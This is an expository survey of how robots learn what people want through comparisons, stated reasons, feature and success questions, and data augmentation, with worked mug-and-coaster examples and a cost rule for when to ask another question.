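In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added a second question to each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They studied how people want a self-driving car to behave, using seven features such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Two choices and seven reasons make 14 combined answers, so each response could provide up to 3.8 bits of information.

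In their model, the probability that the user names feature f is

P(f) ∝ exp(β · θ_f · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|),

where θ_f is the feature's weight in the reward function, Φ_f is its total along a trajectory, and β is higher for users who identify the reason more reliably. A feature can therefore be the reason because it matters a lot or because the two options differ greatly on it. If the handle has a weight of 1 and differs by 2 units, while the coaster's color has a weight of 3 and differs by 1 unit, the products are 2 and 3. With β = 1, a user choosing between these two reasons would name the color 73 percent of the time.

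Ten students with driving experience answered 20 comparisons with the extra question and 20 without it. The researchers learned a reward function from each set, computed the best driving behavior under each function, and asked the students to compare the two behaviors in ten new situations. They chose the behavior learned with the extra question 74 percent of the time. Both methods used 20 comparisons, but the one with the extra question also collected up to 20 reasons, so the experiment doesn't show which method learns more from the same number of answers.

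The extra question may also have improved the comparisons. In a pilot with a few users, Basu and colleagues estimated how reliably people chose the option with the higher reward. Their estimates imply that people would choose correctly between two options half a unit of reward apart 69 percent of the time in ordinary comparisons and 94 percent of the time when they also gave a reason. But when people were asked for a reason, the algorithm had selected pairs that differed on only a few features so that the reasons would be informative, and this may have made the pairs easier to compare.

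Basu and colleagues also simulated users who could skip the question about the reason. This helped when the options differed about equally on several features. But the algorithm learned much less when it tried to predict these skips and choose its questions accordingly. The probability it gave to the correct reward function after 40 questions fell from 0.016 to 0.003. The researchers suspected that their measure of a question's usefulness worked badly with the model of skipping.

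### Learning from what the user leaves out

When people explain a choice, they usually mention only what mattered. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore treated a feature's absence from an explanation as evidence that it was irrelevant.

Suppose a user compares a red mug on a cork coaster, with its handle to the right, and a white mug on a slate coaster, with its handle to the left. The user prefers the first and mentions only the handle. The robot can swap the mugs' colors, the coasters' materials, or both, and assume that the user would still choose the handle on the right. This gives three more training examples from one answer, or 2ᵏ − 1 if the options differ on k unmentioned features.

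Like DFA, this is data augmentation, so one wrong assumption produces several wrong examples. If the mug's color matters more to the user than the handle, but they forgot to mention the color, two of the three new examples are wrong.

Peng and colleagues reduced this risk by swapping only the values in the pair instead of giving each unmentioned feature every possible value. If both mugs had been on blue coasters, the user would have had no reason to mention the coasters' color. Swapping blue for blue changes nothing, but trying every color would teach the robot that color never matters.

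Their method also collects a preference on each feature separately, such as which mushroom has the better color. They tested it on imaginary mushrooms with six features. With simulated answers, it needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward function than learning from ordinary pairwise choices did, especially when only one feature mattered. It also learned faster in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions written by real people.

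The researchers then divided 36 people into three groups of 12, and everyone answered 30 questions. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared their features, and the third did both and described what mattered. Learning from the third group's answers again worked best. The second group took longer than the first and reported more difficulty and frustration, while the third didn't differ significantly from the first on these measures.

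Groups of 12 are too small to show that descriptions require no extra effort. The researchers also gave participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. Participants were explaining a rule they could read, which is easier than working out why they like one coaster better than another.

### When two features always change together

A reason can also help when the robot can't separate two features itself. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube was always the same color during training, so a model could predict every choice from color alone.

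Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason "the cube is larger" into a vector ψ. It represents each trajectory as another vector φ and splits off the part that points in the same direction as the reason,

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ.

Training encourages this part of the reward to account for the user's choice. In the version that did best on most of the cube tests, training also pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for the two options, which discourages the model from using color to explain the choice.

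The researchers then swapped the cubes' colors. In the picking task, a model trained on images from two tasks without reasons preferred the correct behavior in only 16.7 percent of pairs, so it was relying mostly on color. Training with reasons raised this to 70.7 percent. Training on four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, raised the results to 53.3 percent without reasons and 96.0 percent with them. In another test, which used object positions instead of images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the choices raised accuracy from 54.0 to 78.3 percent.

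A program supplied all the choices and reasons, so the reasons were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or hard to collect. A robot with an editor can instead show the user two cubes of the same color but different sizes. The user's choice will then reveal whether size matters, without any explanation.

### Aiming comparisons at what the robot doesn't know

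In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker and colleagues combined comparisons with named features. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, then uses the variance test from their earlier work on ASQ to find features it learned poorly. It then shows pairs of trajectories and asks which is better, instead of requesting more demonstrations.

The robot starts with a probability distribution over the weights of the reward function. The usual approach takes this distribution directly from the demonstrations, including whatever they wrongly imply about neglected features. Merker and colleagues change it for each group of features:

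- **Well-taught features** keep the estimates and the uncertainty from the demonstrations.
- **Underspecified features** get a flat prior, so the demonstrations no longer influence their weights.
- **Irrelevant features** get a prior concentrated near zero. A language model votes ten times on whether each feature is irrelevant, and the prior is narrower when more votes agree.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee has learned to avoid the laptop but knows little about how far to stay from people. If two trajectories differed only in distance to the laptop, the robot would be 95 percent sure which one the user would choose. Asking the user to choose between them would provide 0.29 bits of information if users made no mistakes. A pair that differed only in distance to a person might provide a full bit, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain would ask about people.

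The robot can also name the feature it is uncertain about and ask the user to focus on it when choosing. It then treats the choice as evidence about that feature alone.

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. They made each relevant feature, and each pair of relevant features, underspecified in turn, which gave 20 cases. After five questions, the trajectories chosen with the new prior scored on average 13.0 percent higher than those from the standard method, and after ten, 11.3 percent higher. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one of the stove cases.

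Much of the gain seems to come from discarding misleading evidence. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full prior.

In simulation, when one feature was underspecified, naming the feature helped at first, but scores later declined. The answers contained no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. Because the method limits the total size of the weights, increasing the weight on one feature reduced the others. With the standard prior, naming the feature eventually led to worse results than not naming it.

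### The study with 12 people

Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas with 12 people. Each person used the robot with and without the new prior, and with and without the feature named. In each condition, participants answered ten questions about each of two coffee-carrying tasks. Each task left one feature underspecified, either the distance to the laptop or the distance to a person.

The new prior and the named feature each significantly improved the learned reward function (p < .001 for both), and the combination worked better than the two separate gains would predict (p = .002). Each alone improved the function by about the same amount.

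| Prior | Robot names the feature | Workload (0 to 100) | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| New | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| New | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Naming the feature significantly reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer and understand, while the new prior had no significant effect on any of these. Participants still showed no clear preference among the four conditions (p = .231). One found it helpful to know where to look, while another "liked balancing the [features]" without guidance. A third wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

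The simulations had suggested that naming the feature could hurt with the standard prior, but it helped these participants. This may be because the simulated user weighed all the features correctly without guidance, which real people may find hard. But naming the feature also changed how the robot interpreted the answers, and the study doesn't separate this effect from any improvement in the answers.

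The researchers told participants that all four relevant features mattered and gave the robot the correct list of underspecified features. The results therefore show how well the questions work when the robot's diagnosis is right, but not whether people can explain their own preferences or how much a wrong diagnosis would confuse them.

Comparisons were also less physically demanding than demonstrations. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 in the conditions that named the feature, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who guided the robot's arm in the ASQ study. The difference in overall workload (17.4 versus 24.2) was not significant.

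Even a perfect set of weights would not specify how close to the laptop is too close. It would specify only that farther is better and how much distance matters compared with keeping the cup level.

### Using a feature question to shorten the list

Feature questions can also prepare the way for yes-or-no judgments. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, did this to teach a robot nine spatial concepts, including "near", "above" and "upright". They compared three kinds of question:

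- In a demonstration question, the user arranges the objects and says whether the result is an example of the concept.
- In a label question, the robot arranges the objects in a simulator and the user answers yes or no.
- In a feature question, the robot asks whether the concept involves only one object, whether it depends on absolute or relative positions, or whether the objects' sizes matter.

The label question resembles a success question, but it asks whether a scene fits a concept such as "near" instead of whether a task is complete. Answers to the three feature questions let the robot remove irrelevant measurements before it learned from the labels, which sped up learning for all nine concepts.

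Random arrangements were a poor source of label questions because few of them fit the concept. For seven of the nine concepts, the robot found about eight positive examples for every 100 negative ones. Demonstrations could provide equal numbers of both, and the robot learned most of the concepts faster from demonstrations. But an expert needed ten minutes to give 100 demonstrations and only two minutes to label 100 arrangements.

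The robot found more positive examples when it sometimes added slight random noise to an arrangement that already fit. This is similar to making a variant of a goal example, but without choosing a feature to change. It also asked about arrangements on the boundary of what it had learned so far. With these strategies, it could reach 80 percent accuracy after about 500 labels, or ten minutes of work.

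A program supplied all the answers in these tests, and it had no trouble with the boundary questions that people find hard. Bobu and colleagues also flipped some labels at random. The method tolerated error rates of roughly 1 to 10 percent, but the researchers acknowledge that people's mistakes may not be random. They used the 500 labels to train a neural network on exact positions and orientations. A robot that only needs to test a short list of named features can work with far fewer labels.

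### What each question costs the user

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared how much effort four kinds of response took. Half of their 144 participants taught a simulated spacecraft to land, and the other half worked on image captions. Each person gave demonstrations or captions, judged examples with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two, and marked the part of an example that was best or most relevant. Marking a part was the most mentally demanding in both tasks. Giving demonstrations or captions and making thumbs-up or thumbs-down judgments were the least demanding.

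The thumbs-up judgment is the closest to a success question. Marking part of a landing differs from naming a feature, but both require the user to explain a judgment. Basu's participants thought naming a feature made comparisons easier. They chose the feature from a short list, which may be the better way to ask a user for a reason.

Comparisons are hard to answer when the two options are almost equally good. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) warns that a robot trying to learn as fast as possible often asks misleading or confusing questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) chooses comparisons by information gain, which can avoid some of these questions because it gives a low score to those the user would answer almost at random. How well this works still depends on how accurately the robot models what people find hard.

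A robot can also choose what kind of question to ask as it goes. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no judgments of a trajectory. It divides the expected information from each question by the logarithm of the question's cost, which the researchers assumed to be 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no question. With these costs, the system chooses a yes-or-no question over a comparison if it expects at least 70 percent as much information from it.

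When all questions had the same cost, the system usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. When the researchers assumed different costs for different types of question, it asked more yes-or-no questions. The teachers were simulated, and the researchers present these costs only as an example.

The system's interpretation of a yes also doesn't suit success questions. The simulated teacher said yes if the behavior's reward reached a threshold, but the robot treated a yes as choosing that behavior over all the alternatives the robot had sampled. A user can accept a green coaster without preferring it to the blue one.

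### Choosing and combining questions

A success question is the best choice when the robot has to decide whether a task is finished or a substitute will do. It works well for clear changes that an editor can show accurately. A feature question is better when the feature has many values, when the robot can't draw it convincingly, or when one answer could remove the feature from the list.

Comparisons suit goals that have no obvious point of success, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop. They also help when several outcomes are acceptable and the robot should choose the best, or when it can't satisfy every wish at once. Asking for the reason is most useful when two options differ in several ways and the robot can't make a pair that differs in only one.

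The robot can also name the feature and show the variant together: "I want to know whether the coaster's color matters. Would this green one also have been fine?" The name directs the user's attention to the feature, and the picture makes the question specific. DFA similarly showed an edited scene and asked about the changed concept. As with any spoken description of an edit, the user may miss an error in the picture.

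The robot can catch some of these errors by asking a follow-up after a "no", such as "Is it the green, or something else?" The answer could also reveal a feature missing from the robot's list. In the earlier example, where one edit in ten had an unacceptable side effect, the side effect alone caused about one "no" in five. The robot would need a follow-up for roughly one question in three.

If the user cares about both limits and favorites, the robot can ask success questions first, then ask for comparisons only among the scenes that pass. Suppose the house has blue, green, white and orange coasters. Three success questions show that green and white are acceptable but orange is not. Two comparisons are then enough to find the user's favorite among blue, green and white.

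## Turning the answers into a success test or a policy

Suppose the robot has learned from its questions that the owner wants the mug on the coaster with its handle to the right, and doesn't care what color either object is. The robot can now check finished scenes against the two features that matter. It can also train a reward function on the variants the owner judged, or make new training examples in which the colors change and the robot's actions stay the same.

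### Comparing only the relevant features

Under the matching model, a white mug on a green coaster passes if its handle points right, while the original red mug on its blue coaster fails if the handle points left.

A pass-or-fail test doesn't tell a robot halfway through a task whether it is getting closer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, present StateFactory, which scores progress toward a goal. A language model turns a written description of the scene into a list of objects, each with a name and attributes such as "location: on the table". It describes the goal in the same form. The score is

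r = (1/K) Σₖ maxᵢ [sim(dₖ, dᵢ) · ψ(k, i)],

where K is the number of objects in the goal, dₖ is the name of goal object k, and dᵢ is the name of object i in the scene. The function sim measures how similar two phrases are in meaning, and ψ(k, i) is the average similarity between the attribute values the goal requires and those of object i. StateFactory thus finds the best match for each goal object and averages the results.

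The choice of attributes makes a large difference. Suppose identical values have a similarity of 1, "red" and "white" 0.5, and "left" and "right" 0.4. The goal contains one object, the mug:

| Scene | Goal lists location, handle and color | Goal lists location and handle |
|---|---|---|
| White mug on the coaster, handle right (acceptable) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Red mug on the coaster, handle left (unacceptable) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

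The two scenes score almost the same when color is in the goal, but the acceptable scene scores clearly higher once the owner's answers remove it. The unacceptable scene still scores 0.70 because an average lets one correct attribute make up for a wrong one. A robot could use this score to choose its next action, but it should check every relevant feature separately before it decides the task is finished.

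Shen and colleagues tested StateFactory on 2,454 sequences of actions from five text-based environments, including household tasks and online shopping. They measured error as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true progress, so 0 is perfect. StateFactory's error was 0.297, compared with 0.322 for a language model that judged progress directly. The direct judge did better in two of the five environments. Reward models trained on one environment had errors 138 percent higher on average in environments they had not seen.

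The error fell as the descriptions became more structured, from 0.57 with raw text to 0.43 with a summary, 0.35 with a separate description of each object, and 0.30 with separate attributes. The researchers' explanation is that when the system compares a whole phrase, such as "blue mug on the table", the color acts as noise in tracking the mug's location.

StateFactory's scores also helped an agent choose among possible actions. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 34 to 56 percent. The system never had to recognize a mug in a camera image, and a language model inferred the relevant attributes from written instructions. With a photograph instead of instructions, the user would have to supply those attributes by answering questions.

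### Training on labeled variants

A robot can train a classifier to judge images directly, so that it doesn't have to measure each feature. Every answered success question gives the classifier a labeled example, such as the green coaster as a success or the mug on the bare table as a failure.

A handful of labels is too few to train an image classifier, but the robot can use the matching model to generate more. With five mug colors and five coaster colors, the editor can draw 25 scenes that the owner should accept. Turning the handle in each one gives 25 failures, and moving the mug off the coaster gives 25 more. If the owner was wrong about the coaster's color and only blue is acceptable, 20 of the 25 scenes labeled as successes are actually failures. The classifier could also learn to recognize traces of editing instead of the mug's position, so the robot should edit successes and failures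 to the same extent.

*RoboReward* creates near-misses by changing the instruction instead of the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". A language model writes these alternative instructions, and another check discards those whose scores don't fit a five-level scale.

The researchers trained a reward model with and without the added failures, which included the shortened videos. On the full benchmark, its average error was 0.845 levels with them and 1.450 without. But they had built much of that benchmark with the same procedure. The added examples made almost no difference (0.806 compared with 0.797) on a part of the benchmark that contained robots' natural successes and failures, scored by human evaluators.

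A larger version of the model then supplied rewards for training a real robot arm. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials of each task:

| Source of the rewards | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In earlier simulations, robots learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. Success questions provide only success-or-failure labels. The robot could estimate partial progress by counting how many of the relevant features in a scene match the goal, as long as the user considers those features about equally important.

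Not every altered example should be labeled a failure. *CounterAlign* (2026), which also makes training examples by changing instructions, warns that labeling them all as failures adds systematic errors, because different instructions can share valid actions. The same applies to variants of the photograph. The variant with the green coaster differs from the original, and only the owner's answer shows that it isn't a failure.

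*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for language models on pairs of answers. If the answers differ in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, one is labeled better. To teach the model which differences to ignore, the researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. This training raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4 percent. In the mug example, the photograph would be labeled better than the bare table and tied with the green coaster. The tie would be wrong for an owner who accepts green but prefers blue.

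### Telling the reward function what to ignore

The robot can also build the owner's answers into the training procedure. *Masked IRL* adds a penalty whenever the reward changes in response to something irrelevant:

λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

Here mⱼ is 1 if element j of the state is relevant and 0 if it isn't, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with only element j randomly changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward function gives the photograph 0.9 and the green-coaster variant 0.6, the penalty is 0.3λ. Training reduces this gap unless the demonstrations strongly support it.

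A simpler method deletes the irrelevant elements before computing the reward. This worked when the list of relevant elements was correct, but it did poorly when a language model had made the list, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, because the robot cannot learn from more data that a deleted element mattered. The penalty still helped when the language model made mistakes. On a real robot arm, it reduced the gap between the chosen trajectory and the best available one by 45 percent with the language model's lists and 59 percent with correct lists, compared with a method that used neither.

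### Changing the picture and keeping the actions

If the coaster's color affects neither the goal nor the movement, the robot can recolor the coaster in a recorded demonstration and keep every action, as DFA does.

GenAug, an early system for augmenting robot data, used generative models to edit the data. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes these edits as preserving the demonstrated actions. Later systems often leave the robot and the objects it handles unchanged and edit only the surroundings.

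Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, generate a new room or work surface once, then draw it from the position of each camera so that all the views agree. They had 1,793 demonstrations of three tasks, one of which was placing a cup on a saucer. They trained one set of policies on the original recordings and another on a set of the same size in which half the recordings had new surroundings. Each policy had 50 trials per condition on a real robot:

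| Test scene | Cup task, original data | Cup task, half altered | All tasks, original data | All tasks, half altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 86% | 72% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Unfamiliar objects nearby | 16% | 52% | 18.0% | 45.3% |
| Steel work surface | 78% | 80% | 50.7% | 67.3% |

Training with altered surroundings more than tripled the cup policy's success rate among unfamiliar objects, but lowered it by 14 percentage points in the original setting. This drop amounts to seven trials out of 50, which could be chance. The researchers also trained only one policy for each task and dataset.

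The new surroundings may not need to be realistic. In a separate comparison with longer training, policies trained on crude distortions of the background succeeded in 52 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects, compared with 66 percent for Augmentron, whose training set was 50 percent larger.

In *RoboAug*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added 250 altered recordings to 50 demonstrations of each task and tested the policies with new backgrounds, lighting and nearby objects. Average success rose from 9 to 47 percent on one robot arm, from 16 to 60 percent on a two-armed robot, and from 19 to 67 percent on a humanoid. Some of the gain came from a change to the training objective. On three of the tasks, the altered recordings alone raised the average from 13 to 46 percent, and adding the changed objective raised it to 56 percent.

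These methods fail if the software misidentifies what it should protect. If it misses an object, the image generator can paint over that object, and the policy may learn to grasp empty space.

Protecting the handled objects from edits also means that the policy never sees a coaster of a different color. *ExoGS* (2026) does vary the color of objects, and it reports that policies trained only on real data often failed completely when colors, backgrounds or lighting changed. Varying an object's color is suitable only if the owner accepts any color.

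### When the goal stays the same but the action changes

*RoboPaint* (2026) redraws a robot's demonstrations so that the objects it handles appear to be made of other materials. Suppose the owner of a ceramic mug says a glass one would be just as good. The robot redraws its demonstration with a glass mug but keeps the original grip. If glass is more slippery, the new recording shows the robot succeeding with a grip that would actually drop the mug.

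The owner answered correctly. The success question was about the finished scene, where material is irrelevant, but the robot also needed to know whether the same actions would work. The two properties can combine in several ways:

| Feature | Does it matter to the goal? | Do the same actions work? | What to do with the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaster's color | No | Yes | Recolor the coaster and keep the actions |
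| Coaster's place on the table | No | No | Move the coaster and shift the actions to match |
| Mug's material | No | Perhaps not | Test the grip or record a new demonstration |
| Handle's direction | Yes | No | Keep the final direction as shown |

In *ShapeGen*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot hanging a mug on a rack by its handle. Replaying the same motion with a differently shaped mug failed every time, because the handle was not where the motion required it to be.

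ShapeGen corrects the actions as well as the camera image. A person spends about a minute marking the important points in a demonstration, such as the upper corner of the handle and where the gripper holds the mug. The system finds the corresponding points on another mug, positions that mug so that its handle meets the rack, and moves the gripper to match. It then generates the scene the camera would have recorded.

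The researchers made 15 such recordings from each of five demonstrations. With mugs in neither the original nor the generated data, success rose from 1 in 20 trials to 9. It rose from 7 to 15 when the robot had to position a kettle, but only from 11 to 12 when it had to pour water. The researchers did not train a policy on new shapes with uncorrected actions, so these numbers combine the benefits of seeing more shapes and correcting the movements.

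A correction based on shape wouldn't work for the glass mug, which may have the same shape as the ceramic one. The robot would have to try a gentle lift, simulate the friction or ask for a demonstration. The owner can say whether glass is acceptable, but may not know how hard a gripper should squeeze it.

### Two kinds of mistake

If the robot treats a relevant feature as irrelevant, it accepts wrong outcomes. For example, it puts the mug on a green coaster and counts the task as complete, although the owner wanted blue. The opposite error makes it reject acceptable outcomes. When any color would do, it may leave the mug in the kitchen because it can't find a blue coaster, or fail with a green one because it trained only on blue.

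The robot can notice a needless refusal because it knows it has found a green coaster and no blue one, and it can ask at that point. If it wrongly accepts a scene, the scene has passed the robot's own test, so the robot can't notice the mistake and the owner has to discover it.

Language models make both the overcautious mistake of keeping irrelevant elements and the mistake of discarding relevant ones. In *Masked IRL*'s tests with clear instructions, the model marked every relevant element as relevant, but 21 percent of the elements it marked were irrelevant. When the instructions were vague, such as "Stay away", it missed 9 percent of the relevant elements, and 47 percent of the elements it marked were irrelevant.

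### When to stop asking

The costs of these mistakes determine whether another question is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that a feature matters, given the answers so far. Let A be the total cost of ignoring the feature if it matters, B the total cost of insisting on it if it doesn't, and c the cost of a question. Without asking, the robot can expect to lose qA by ignoring the feature or (1 − q)B by insisting on it, and it should choose the smaller loss. A correct answer would remove that loss, so the robot should ask when

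c < min(qA, (1 − q)B),

which is the same as

c/A < q < 1 − c/B.

It can stop when no remaining feature has a probability in this range.

Suppose the robot expects to find no blue coaster on ten occasions. If it wrongly uses another color, the owner spends two minutes each time correcting the mistake, so A is 20 minutes. If it wrongly insists on blue, the owner spends one minute each time putting the mug down, so B is 10 minutes. A question takes 15 seconds, or 0.25 minutes. The robot should ask if the probability that color matters is between 1.25 and 97.5 percent. At the 10 percent used earlier, ignoring color would take two minutes of the owner's time on average, so the question is worth asking.

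If the robot will do the job only once and has a one-in-ten chance of finding no blue coaster, A is 0.2 minutes and B is 0.1. Either mistake wastes less time than asking, so the robot shouldn't ask. If a hot mug could ruin an antique table, A is far larger for the mug's position, and the robot should ask even if it is almost sure of the answer.

The same calculation works when answers are unreliable. Suppose 10 percent are wrong. After a "yes" to the green coaster, the probability that color matters falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, just below the lower limit, so the robot can stop. After a "no", it rises only to 50 percent, because a mistaken "no" was as likely as a correct one, so the robot should test another color.

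Judging each feature separately can make the robot stop asking too soon. Suppose ten minor features each have a 0.5 percent chance of mattering, and A is again 20 minutes. Ignoring one feature loses 0.1 minutes on average, which is too little to justify a question, but ignoring all ten loses a full minute. The robot can instead show the user one variant that changes all ten, which takes 0.25 minutes to judge. About one time in 20, the user says no and the robot needs up to four more questions to find the reason. With these follow-ups, the group question takes about 0.3 minutes on average, so it is worth asking.

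The robot can also wait to ask. If it requires blue for now and asks only when it finds a green coaster, a wrong guess leads to one later question instead of ten failed attempts. Asking early makes more sense when the owner may be out later, or when an interruption would annoy them more than another question in the original conversation.

### What one "yes" covers

These calculations left out owners who accept some colors and reject others.

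Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent chance that the owner will accept any color, a 20 percent chance that the owner will accept only blue, and a 20 percent chance that the owner will accept some colors but not others, with even odds for each color except blue. Before the robot asks, the chance that the owner will accept green is 70 percent. A "yes" to green rules out "only blue" and raises the probability of "any color" to 86 percent. The chance that the owner will accept orange is then 93 percent, which leaves about one chance in 14 of a "no". If the owner accepts orange too, the probability for the next color is 96 percent.

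The size of this step depends on how alike the colors are. Someone who likes cool colors would accept both blue and green, so the calculation gives a "yes" to green too much weight as evidence about orange. This is another reason to first test a color far from the original.

The robot should store the answer as the owner gave it, with blue and green accepted and every other color untested. It can then use a green coaster freely and ask about an orange one if it finds one. Costinescu and Burschka's allowed ranges do the same for quantities. When the robot makes training data, it can recolor the coaster green without risk to this owner's goal, but making copies in every color would assume the owner accepts colors the robot never asked about.

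### When to ask again

An answer can also stop being true when something else changes. The owner may have insisted on the coaster because the mug in the photograph was full of hot coffee, and may not care where an empty mug goes. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) study this kind of change in *Context Matters*. For example, a robot's distance from a stove hardly matters when the stove is off, but matters more as the stove heats up.

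Their robot shows the user two states and asks which one better respects a named feature, such as distance from the stove. The user can also answer "equal." If the stove is off in both states, that answer shows that the distance doesn't matter in that setting. The robot uses the answers to learn how the rest of the scene changes each feature's importance.

Twelve people taught a simulated robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove, depending on how sharp the utensil was or how hot the stove was. They rated what it learned from 25 answers above the unadjusted feature. Ratings rose again with 50 answers but leveled off by 100. Most people wouldn't answer nearly that many questions about a coaster, but this robot was learning a gradual relationship instead of a yes or no.

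The participants also disagreed with one another. For distance from a person, six shared a general preference and the other six described five variations. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. So one user's answers can give the robot only a starting estimate for the next user.

To know when an answer may no longer apply, the robot has to record who gave it and what the scene looked like. It can then raise q when something changes that was the same in every scene the user judged. If q was 1.2 percent for the coaster's color and a dinner party with a matching table setting raises it to 10 percent, the robot should ask again under the earlier rule. A new shade of green would barely change q, so the robot should not ask.

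Some changes affect only the actions. If the robot gets a new gripper, the owner's opinion of glass mugs is still valid, but the robot has to check again whether it can hold one. A guest who moves in may change the goal instead, for example by wanting the handle on the left, but the old grip still works.
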